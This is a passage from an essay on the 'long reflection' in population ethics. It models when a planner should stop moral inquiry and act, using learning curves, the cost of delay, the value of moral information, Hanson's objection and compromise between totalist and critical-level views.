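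In *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023), Andreas Freivogel used the same kind of model to test whether people with different starting points would come to agree. He found that the process increased agreement but did not lead everyone to a single position. This is mildly encouraging for an anti-realist planner, who could expect reflection to reduce the number of positions she has to reconcile. However, the modeller fixes the sentences and the logical relations between them at the start, while in real disputes philosophers keep thinking of new ones. Someone who had settled on a threshold of 4 before learning about the sadistic conclusion would have to start adjusting again. The proof that reflection must end therefore applies only if people eventually stop producing relevant new arguments.

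### Unknowable and indeterminate answers

If moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, some could be impossible for anyone to discover. In *Unknowable Obligations* (1995), Roy Sorensen imagines someone with two buttons. One will destroy the city of Greensboro and the other will save it, and she has no way of telling which is which. Sorensen holds that she still ought to press the button that saves the city.

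The person in this example knows the moral principle but lacks an empirical fact, so the case doesn't show that a principle, or a number such as α, could be unknowable. Vague words might provide a case that does. Sorensen also defends the view that they have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, so that there is an exact number of grains at which a collection of sand becomes a heap. If "a life worth living" works in the same way, there is an exact level of welfare at which a life becomes worth living, and people could narrow it down but never find it. A planner could accept that unless her decision depended on lives very close to the boundary.

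Stenseke suggests a moral tractability thesis that would rule out some unknowable obligations. On this thesis, a theory that aims to guide action should only require its followers to solve problems that they have the resources to solve, which is a computational version of the old idea that nobody has an obligation to do the impossible. If every true moral theory had to meet this standard, the difficulty of moral questions would be limited by the abilities of whoever had to act. But realists can distinguish between what makes an act right and what people should have in mind when they choose. Totalism might be true even if people did better by following simpler rules. Stenseke's thesis would then limit only the difficulty of the rules, and the value of α could still be out of reach, though realism doesn't imply that it is.

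Other questions may have no answer. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* denies that people have "true values" that cover every situation. Human values are clear in familiar circumstances, but in unfamiliar ones people construct them as they go along, often with more than one way to do so. Another commenter points out that people can want one thing, enjoy another and approve of a third afterwards. Graphics attract people to a video game, the gameplay keeps them there, and the story is what they want to talk about later. There may be no fact about which of these matters most to the game's quality. The people in C might likewise enjoy their lives at a level of 9 and approve of them at a level of 2, with no correct way to combine the two scores. One reply is that competent reflection may well answer such questions eventually, but that people probably won't know whether it can until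 they have done a lot more philosophy.

Indeterminacy needn't make an inquiry endless. Suppose every value of α between 0.5 and 1 is equally acceptable and no others are. C ranks first on all of them, so a planner can choose C. If the acceptable range is instead 0.5 to 3, there is no fact about whether C is better than A, and a philosopher who established this would have completed the inquiry. But she might find this very hard to establish, because centuries of disagreement would look much the same whether α was indeterminate, unknowable or merely difficult to work out.

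### Questions that lead to more questions

Ethics might have no end even if people could answer each question in it. Kaarel Hänni, who works on AI alignment, has argued that some subjects, such as mathematics, are infinite, so that however much people discover, almost everything remains to be discovered. A theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 gives mathematicians a precise reason to expect this of their subject. It shows that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and explicit enough for a computer to list, leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. If someone adds axioms to settle those statements, the new system leaves others undecided.

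Nobody has proved anything similar about the principles of ethics, but Stoljar's account of philosophical progress, on which a new question replaces each old one, points the same way. How much work this implies depends on how many new questions each answer raises. If there are ten open questions now, and each answer raises m new ones on average, the expected total is

10 / (1 − m)

as long as m is less than 1. With m at 0.5, people have to answer 20 questions in all. With m at 0.9 they have to answer 100, and with m at 0.99, 1,000. If m is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite. Nobody has measured m for ethics, and a small error in the estimate could make the difference between a long job and an endless one. AI could also change it, since a system that produces answers faster will presumably notice new questions faster too.

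One reply is that a person can make a particular decision without answering every moral question. Someone who has narrowed the moral views to totalism and critical-level views needs to know only whether α is above or below about 1.1 to choose between A, B and C. Adding options needn't add many moral questions. The planner with 60 policies has about a billion billion combinations to compare, but once she has α and a way to score welfare, the remaining work is computation.

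This is a good reply to the claim that endless inquiry makes every decision endlessly hard, but it doesn't establish a maximum difficulty. A short list of questions can still include one that would take a million years to answer, or that nobody can ever answer. Even if people could answer every question, making the total work finite, they might be unable to calculate that total in advance, as with the running times of Turing machines.

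The list can also grow as people work through it. A planner might think she needs only α, then find that she also has to know whether the digital beings in C are conscious, and whether copies of the same mind count once or many times. How long the list gets depends on the decision. Someone choosing a policy for one settlement for ten years may need two or three moral answers, none very precise. It's hard to name a moral question that would be safe to leave out when choosing what to do with every galaxy humanity could ever reach, if the choice can't be changed later.

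## Deciding when to stop investigating and act

A planner with such a list of questions may never reach the end of it and can't know beforehand how long it will get, but she can still decide when to stop. People looking for a flat stop when they expect to lose more than they gain from another month of looking, even though they don't know how long it would take to see every flat in the city. The planner can make the same comparison in ethics if she can put rough numbers on the gains from further thought and the losses from delay.

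### The best time to stop thinking

A simple model that has circulated online treats the decision as a choice between two options, one right and one wrong. Someone who chooses immediately has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If she thinks first, her chance rises towards a ceiling, quickly at the beginning and then more slowly:

chance of being right after t years = c − (c − 0.5) × e^(−kt).

Here c is the ceiling on her chance of being right and k is her learning rate. If she does half of her total learning in the first ten years, k is (ln 2)/10, or 0.0693. With a ceiling of 95 per cent, her chance of being right is then 72.5 per cent after ten years and about 84 per cent after twenty.

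The right option gains her a prize, M, and the wrong one loses her the same amount. Choosing with a chance p of being right is therefore worth (2p − 1) × M on average, which is nothing at 50 per cent. The prize also shrinks at a rate r for every year she waits. Putting these together, choosing after t years is worth

M × (2c − 1) × (1 − e^(−kt)) × e^(−rt).

As time passes, the third factor grows because she learns, and the fourth shrinks because she waits. She should stop when another moment of thought raises the third factor by the same proportion as the delay lowers the fourth, which happens when

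k / (e^(kt) − 1) = r.

Rearranging this gives

best thinking time = (1/k) × ln(1 + k/r).

How long someone should investigate before acting doesn't depend on how much is at stake, because doubling the stakes doubles both the gain from more thinking and the loss from waiting. Someone deciding the future of a galaxy should therefore think for as long as someone deciding the future of a village, if they learn equally fast and lose the same proportion of what is at stake each year.

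The size of the prize would affect how long she should think if each year of thinking cost a fixed amount of money. Suppose the prize doesn't shrink, but she gives up a salary of $50,000 a year while she thinks, and her ceiling is 95 per cent. She should then think for about three years over a prize of $1 million and about 36 years over $10 million. A prize of less than about $800,000 would not be worth any thought. Humanity's choice about the universe is more like the case in which the prize shrinks, because a long delay mainly puts the prize itself at risk.

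### The cost of delay

In the model's original example, delay costs the decision-maker 30 per cent a year, because she could otherwise invest her prize in a booming economy. This cost is so high that, with k at 0.0693, she should think for only three years before acting. By then she has done 19 per cent of the learning she could ever do, and her chance of being right is 58 per cent, a little better than a coin toss.

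In another version, growth starts at 8 per cent and accelerates without limit over the next 22 years. The best thinking time is then about 6.8 years, compared with nine if growth stayed at 8 per cent for ever, so accelerating growth is a reason to stop thinking sooner.

For a long reflection, r could be the yearly risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's future before anyone has chosen. If that risk is 0.1 per cent, the best length of time to think is about 61 years. If AI makes learning a hundred times faster, that length falls to about 1.3 years.

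Delay also reduces what humanity could ever reach, because the universe is expanding. According to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), about 95 per cent of the galaxies we can observe are already out of reach, even at the speed of light, which leaves about 20 billion. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) estimates that we lose "about one part in five billion" of these each year, or roughly four galaxies. He calls this slow because he cares about the proportion of humanity's potential that is lost. At that rate, waiting a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of the remaining galaxies out of reach.

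| Yearly cost of delay | Best thinking time | Chance of being right by then, with a 95% ceiling | Best thinking time with learning 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 years | 58% | 5.5 months |
| 1% | 30 years | 89% | 11 months |
| 0.1% | 61 years | 94% | 1.3 years |
| One part in 5 billion | 284 years | 95% | 3.5 years |

When the rate of loss is small, halving it adds only about ten years to the best thinking time, because by then each further decade of thinking gains half as much as the one before. The rate in the last row is five million times smaller than in the row above, but the thinking time is less than five times as long. To justify MacAskill's 10,000 years at Ord's rate of loss, people in the model would have to take about 440 years to do half of their learning.

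The losses from waiting add together, so any noticeable risk of catastrophe makes the loss of galaxies negligible by comparison. But the planner should count only the part of the risk that acting would remove. If a pandemic is equally likely before and after she chooses a moral view, waiting to choose doesn't increase that risk. Settling other star systems might protect humanity from disasters on a single planet, so the risk of those disasters counts against delaying settlement. Settlement could also create new dangers, in which case waiting might reduce the risk.

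The last row applies if the remaining yearly risk is well below one in five billion by the time the reflection starts. That standard is demanding, but a civilisation that hoped to last as long as the stars would have to meet it anyway. To keep its total risk over a hundred trillion years at 0.1 per cent, it would need a yearly risk of about one in a hundred million billion.

### Where the model can go wrong

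The ceiling drops out of the formula only because the planner starts from 50 per cent, where acting is worth nothing and so she loses nothing by delaying. Suppose instead that she starts from 60 per cent and loses 0.1 per cent a year by delaying. She should think for 58 years if her ceiling is 95 per cent, but only 27 if it is 61 per cent. She cannot know which ceiling she faces. Her learning rate is also uncertain, because nobody can tell when she has done half of her learning without knowing how much there is to learn.

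Learning may also follow a very different curve. In Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty, success is equally likely in each tenfold range of labour, so progress keeps slowing without approaching a known end. Suppose human specialists add 154 person-years a year to the 10,000 already spent, and the problem may need up to 10^14. If they have solved it when the planner stops, their advice leads her to the right option; otherwise she has a 50 per cent chance of choosing it. She can't tell whether they have succeeded. With a loss of 0.1 per cent for each year of delay, the best thinking time rises from 61 years to about 430, after which she has only a 54 per cent chance of being right. Nobody knows which curve fits ethics better.

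The assumption that an error loses as much as success gains matters most when the loss from delay is large. If an error instead gains and loses nothing, someone with a ceiling of 95 per cent who faces a 30 per cent loss from delay should choose at once instead of thinking for three years. If the loss from delay is 0.1 per cent, she should still think for about 51 years.

Stopping as soon as another year of thought would lose more than it gains can also be a mistake. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent a year for ten years, while people get some dangerous technology under control, and 0.1 per cent a year after that. The planner can escape the risk by acting, and if she follows the formula she will act after 7.6 years. On average this gets her 19 per cent of the most she could achieve. Waiting until year 61 would get her an average of 34 per cent, even though humanity has a nearly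 two-in-three chance of not surviving the first decade. She therefore has to compare acting now with acting at every later date, including dates after a period of high risk has ended.

Finally, the model assumes that the planner can't affect how much is lost by delay. But a company developing advanced AI helps determine how fast the economy grows and how dangerous the world becomes, so its decision to wait may change both.

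### The value of moral information

A planner who doesn't trust any learning curve can ask what a particular inquiry would be worth. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord devote a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* to moral information, which reduces uncertainty about what one ought to do. The usual way to value information is to compare how well someone would choose with and without it.

The planner from the earlier example is split evenly between totalism and a critical-level view with a threshold of 4. Averaged across the two views, the small, happy population A is worth 800 to her, and the larger population C, whose people have much lower welfare, is worth zero. If she has to choose now, she chooses A.

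Suppose she could first find out for certain which view is right. She would create C, worth 2,000, if totalism is right, and A, worth 600, if the critical-level view is right. The average is 1,300, so the information is worth 500. If delay reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1 per cent a year, she could wait about 485 years for the information and still do as well as by choosing A today.

An inquiry that falls short of certainty is worth less, and may be worth nothing. Suppose a study points to the right view 70 per cent of the time. If it favours totalism, she becomes 70 per cent confident in totalism, but she needs 72 per cent to choose C. She would choose A whatever the result, so she shouldn't wait even a day for the study. A study that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 140, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time is worth 320.

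In the thinking-time model, the first year of thought is always the most valuable. Here, the early part of an inquiry has no value on its own, so a planner who judged each year separately would never begin. She needs to look far enough ahead to see whether the inquiry could eventually change her choice.

Realists and anti-realists can use the same calculation. A realist can treat the study as evidence about a moral fact, while an anti-realist can treat it as a prediction of what she would accept after more reflection. Both have trouble with views they haven't thought of. If there is a third theory on which A and C are both terrible, finding it might be worth far more than 500, but the planner can't include it in the calculation until someone proposes it.

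### Signs that it is time to stop

A whole society would be unlikely to agree on the numbers these calculations need. It might instead look for signs that it has reflected enough to act, and supporters of the long reflection have suggested several.

The clearest sign that it is time to stop investigating would be that people had converged on one moral view, or a few closely related ones, with high confidence. But many past societies would have passed this test. *For A Deep Reflection* points out that humans who settled the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, and sixty years ago they would have taken segregation. Those societies also thought they had avoided major moral errors. In a comment under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai worries that humanity might stop reflecting early out of collective overconfidence. Convergence is better evidence if groups that reflected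 separately arrive at the same view, and if confident people in that society have usually been right about things they could check.

People might instead settle into different but compatible views, so that everyone can pursue their own idea of the good without interfering with anyone else. Whether views are compatible depends on what people can do. While settlers can create only lives as good as those in A, totalists and critical-level theorists will both welcome more of them. The two groups come into conflict once somebody can create C. Compatible views among those who take part also don't ensure a good outcome for everyone else. Farmers and meat-eaters, for example, have compatible views about factory farming, but the animals have no say in it.

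A time limit set in advance guarantees that the reflection will end, but it is hard to choose the right limit. Suppose a society expects to do half of its learning in ten years, loses 0.1 per cent a year by waiting, and sets a limit of 61 years. If half the learning actually takes forty years, the society should have allowed 168 years, and it will stop with about a third of its learning still to do. If half the learning takes two years, 17 years would have been enough. A deadline also gives people who are content with the current majority view a reason to stall until time runs out.

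The society could also measure how often new arguments change people's minds, and keep investigating for as long as they do. By this test, philosophers might have stopped in 2009, since most of their answers moved by less than two percentage points over the next eleven years. The test can mislead, because people can stop changing their minds when they are stubborn, tired or afraid of their neighbours, or go on changing them for ever without getting any closer to an answer.

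Even open-minded people may go a long time without meeting an argument that changes their minds. If important new arguments turn up at random, once every fifty years on average, any given decade has an 82 per cent chance of passing without one. People would have to wait 150 years for the chance of seeing none to fall to 5 per cent. AI that produced arguments faster would shorten this wait, if people had time to consider them.

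The end of a fixed period is the only one of these signs that is certain to come. A society that wants to be sure of stopping therefore has to agree beforehand on what it will do if people still disagree.

### Hanson's objection

All of this assumes that humanity can put off irreversible choices while it thinks. Hanson argues that it can't do so for centuries without an extremely intrusive government. Much irreversible change comes from many small choices that push in the same direction, so there is no single decision that somebody could forbid. For example, cities came to depend on cars because millions of people bought them and builders laid out suburbs for them. Nobody decided on that outcome, and reversing it would now be enormously expensive. Hanson thinks such changes can build up within a few decades.

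Preventing nuclear war or a pandemic means controlling a fairly small number of dangerous activities, but preventing all practically irreversible change would mean supervising ordinary life everywhere. Hanson thinks coordination on this scale would amount to world government.

He also doubts that such a regime would end. People who grew up in a static society devoted to discussing values might come to see it as ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to do so. The reflection would then cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. Some of Hanson's readers reply that people can live happily without rapid change, since most of human history was static compared with the last two centuries. But people who are comfortable in a static society are less likely to leave it.

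Hanson accepts that people might slow down change in a few areas for a limited time, which is closer to what Ord and MacAskill have in mind. Delaying only radical steps, such as settling the galaxy, would leave people free to build cities as they liked. It would still require strict enforcement, because a single self-replicating probe could carry one group's values far beyond everyone else's reach. If the chance of someone launching such a probe undetected is 1 per cent each year, the chance of it happening is 5 per cent over five years and 95 per cent over 300 years.

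### A shorter pause, or none

That difference is the main appeal of a short reflection with a great deal of help from AI. *For A Deep Reflection* concedes that nobody could freeze progress for 1,000 years while people thought, and proposes a few years of AI-assisted reflection instead. That is also shorter than the few decades in which Hanson expects small changes to become irreversible.

This reply works only if AI speeds up moral thinking more than it speeds up everything else. If AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, small choices might transform society irreversibly within three or four years. People would then have no more time to think, relative to the pace of change, than they have now. Stopping those changes would take the kind of control that worries Hanson, though for a shorter time.

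A reader of the essay would rather people reflected while expanding. The reader argues that people might die out while they are thinking, and that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people check them against the world. If each step in an argument has a 1 per cent chance of being mistaken, an argument of 100 steps has a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. On this view, people have to try things to find their moral errors, as they do with other errors. Larks's worry that a society without growth or competition would reason badly also supports reflecting while expanding.

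Expansion is one of the irreversible steps that the reflection is supposed to delay, because whoever reaches other galaxies first may keep them. A small, reversible expansion would avoid part of this problem. For example, humanity could use 1 per cent of the resources within its reach to try out different kinds of society, and leave the rest alone. Even if it wasted all of that 1 per cent, it would lose only as much as it would by waiting ten years at a loss of 0.1 per cent a year. At Ord's rate of loss, however, 1 per cent is equivalent to 50 million years of waiting, so a very safe civilisation should be much slower to use it.

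A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests taking small steps, seeing what happens after each one and then deliberating about the next. The commenter would begin with changes that almost everyone supports, such as ending poverty, and avoid pushing any one set of values to its limit. This is a sensible way to govern while questions remain open. It is less helpful for deciding whether to create population C, because there may be no small version of that choice that both sides would accept.

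### Compromise as a fallback

If people can't agree on the right values, they can still bargain. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world that follows a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10 per cent of the value of a world optimised for the right values. The blogger also guesses that a world nobody has optimised for any moral view would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the compromise.

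If we take those limits as exact, a world guided by the right values is worth 100, the compromise 10 and the unguided world 1. If a failed search would leave people with the unguided world, they should turn down the compromise and keep looking for the right values only if their chance of success is more than about 9 per cent. If they could return to the compromise after failing, a 61-year search that lost 0.1 per cent of the value each year would be worthwhile with a chance of success of just 0.7 per cent. The numbers are guesses, but agreeing on a fallback early makes a long inquiry much less risky.

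Some compromises work better than others. The most obvious is to divide the resources equally and let each side do what it likes with its share. If totalists use their half to create a population like C, and critical-level theorists use theirs to create one like A, the result is worth 1,500 to a totalist but −700 to a critical-level theorist, who would prefer an empty universe. Using everything to create A would be worth 1,000 to the totalist and 600 to the critical-level theorist. Both would prefer this to an empty universe, although the totalist gets only half of what she wanted. In practice she might have to give up much more. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the best world on a critical-level view could have as little as 1 per cent of the value that totalists believe is possible.

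The blogger also suggests a deal in which people's existing values govern the region of space around Earth, while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. Anyone who cares mainly about human life as we know it would give up almost nothing, since our galaxy is one of about 20 billion within reach. The deal could satisfy most people, but it wouldn't settle the dispute about α, because totalists and critical-level theorists would still disagree about how to fill the other galaxies.

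A realist can see a compromise as a hedge that puts some of the universe to good use whichever theory is true. For some anti-realists, a fair agreement between people who have reflected may be the best possible outcome.

People would probably find it easier to agree on a fallback before the reflection started, while nobody knew which view would end up with the most supporters. They could also require a strong consensus to extend the reflection and let it end otherwise, so that a small group could not use the veto that worries Hanson to prolong it forever. But any group that benefited from the fallback would then have a reason to block an extension, even if people were close to an answer.
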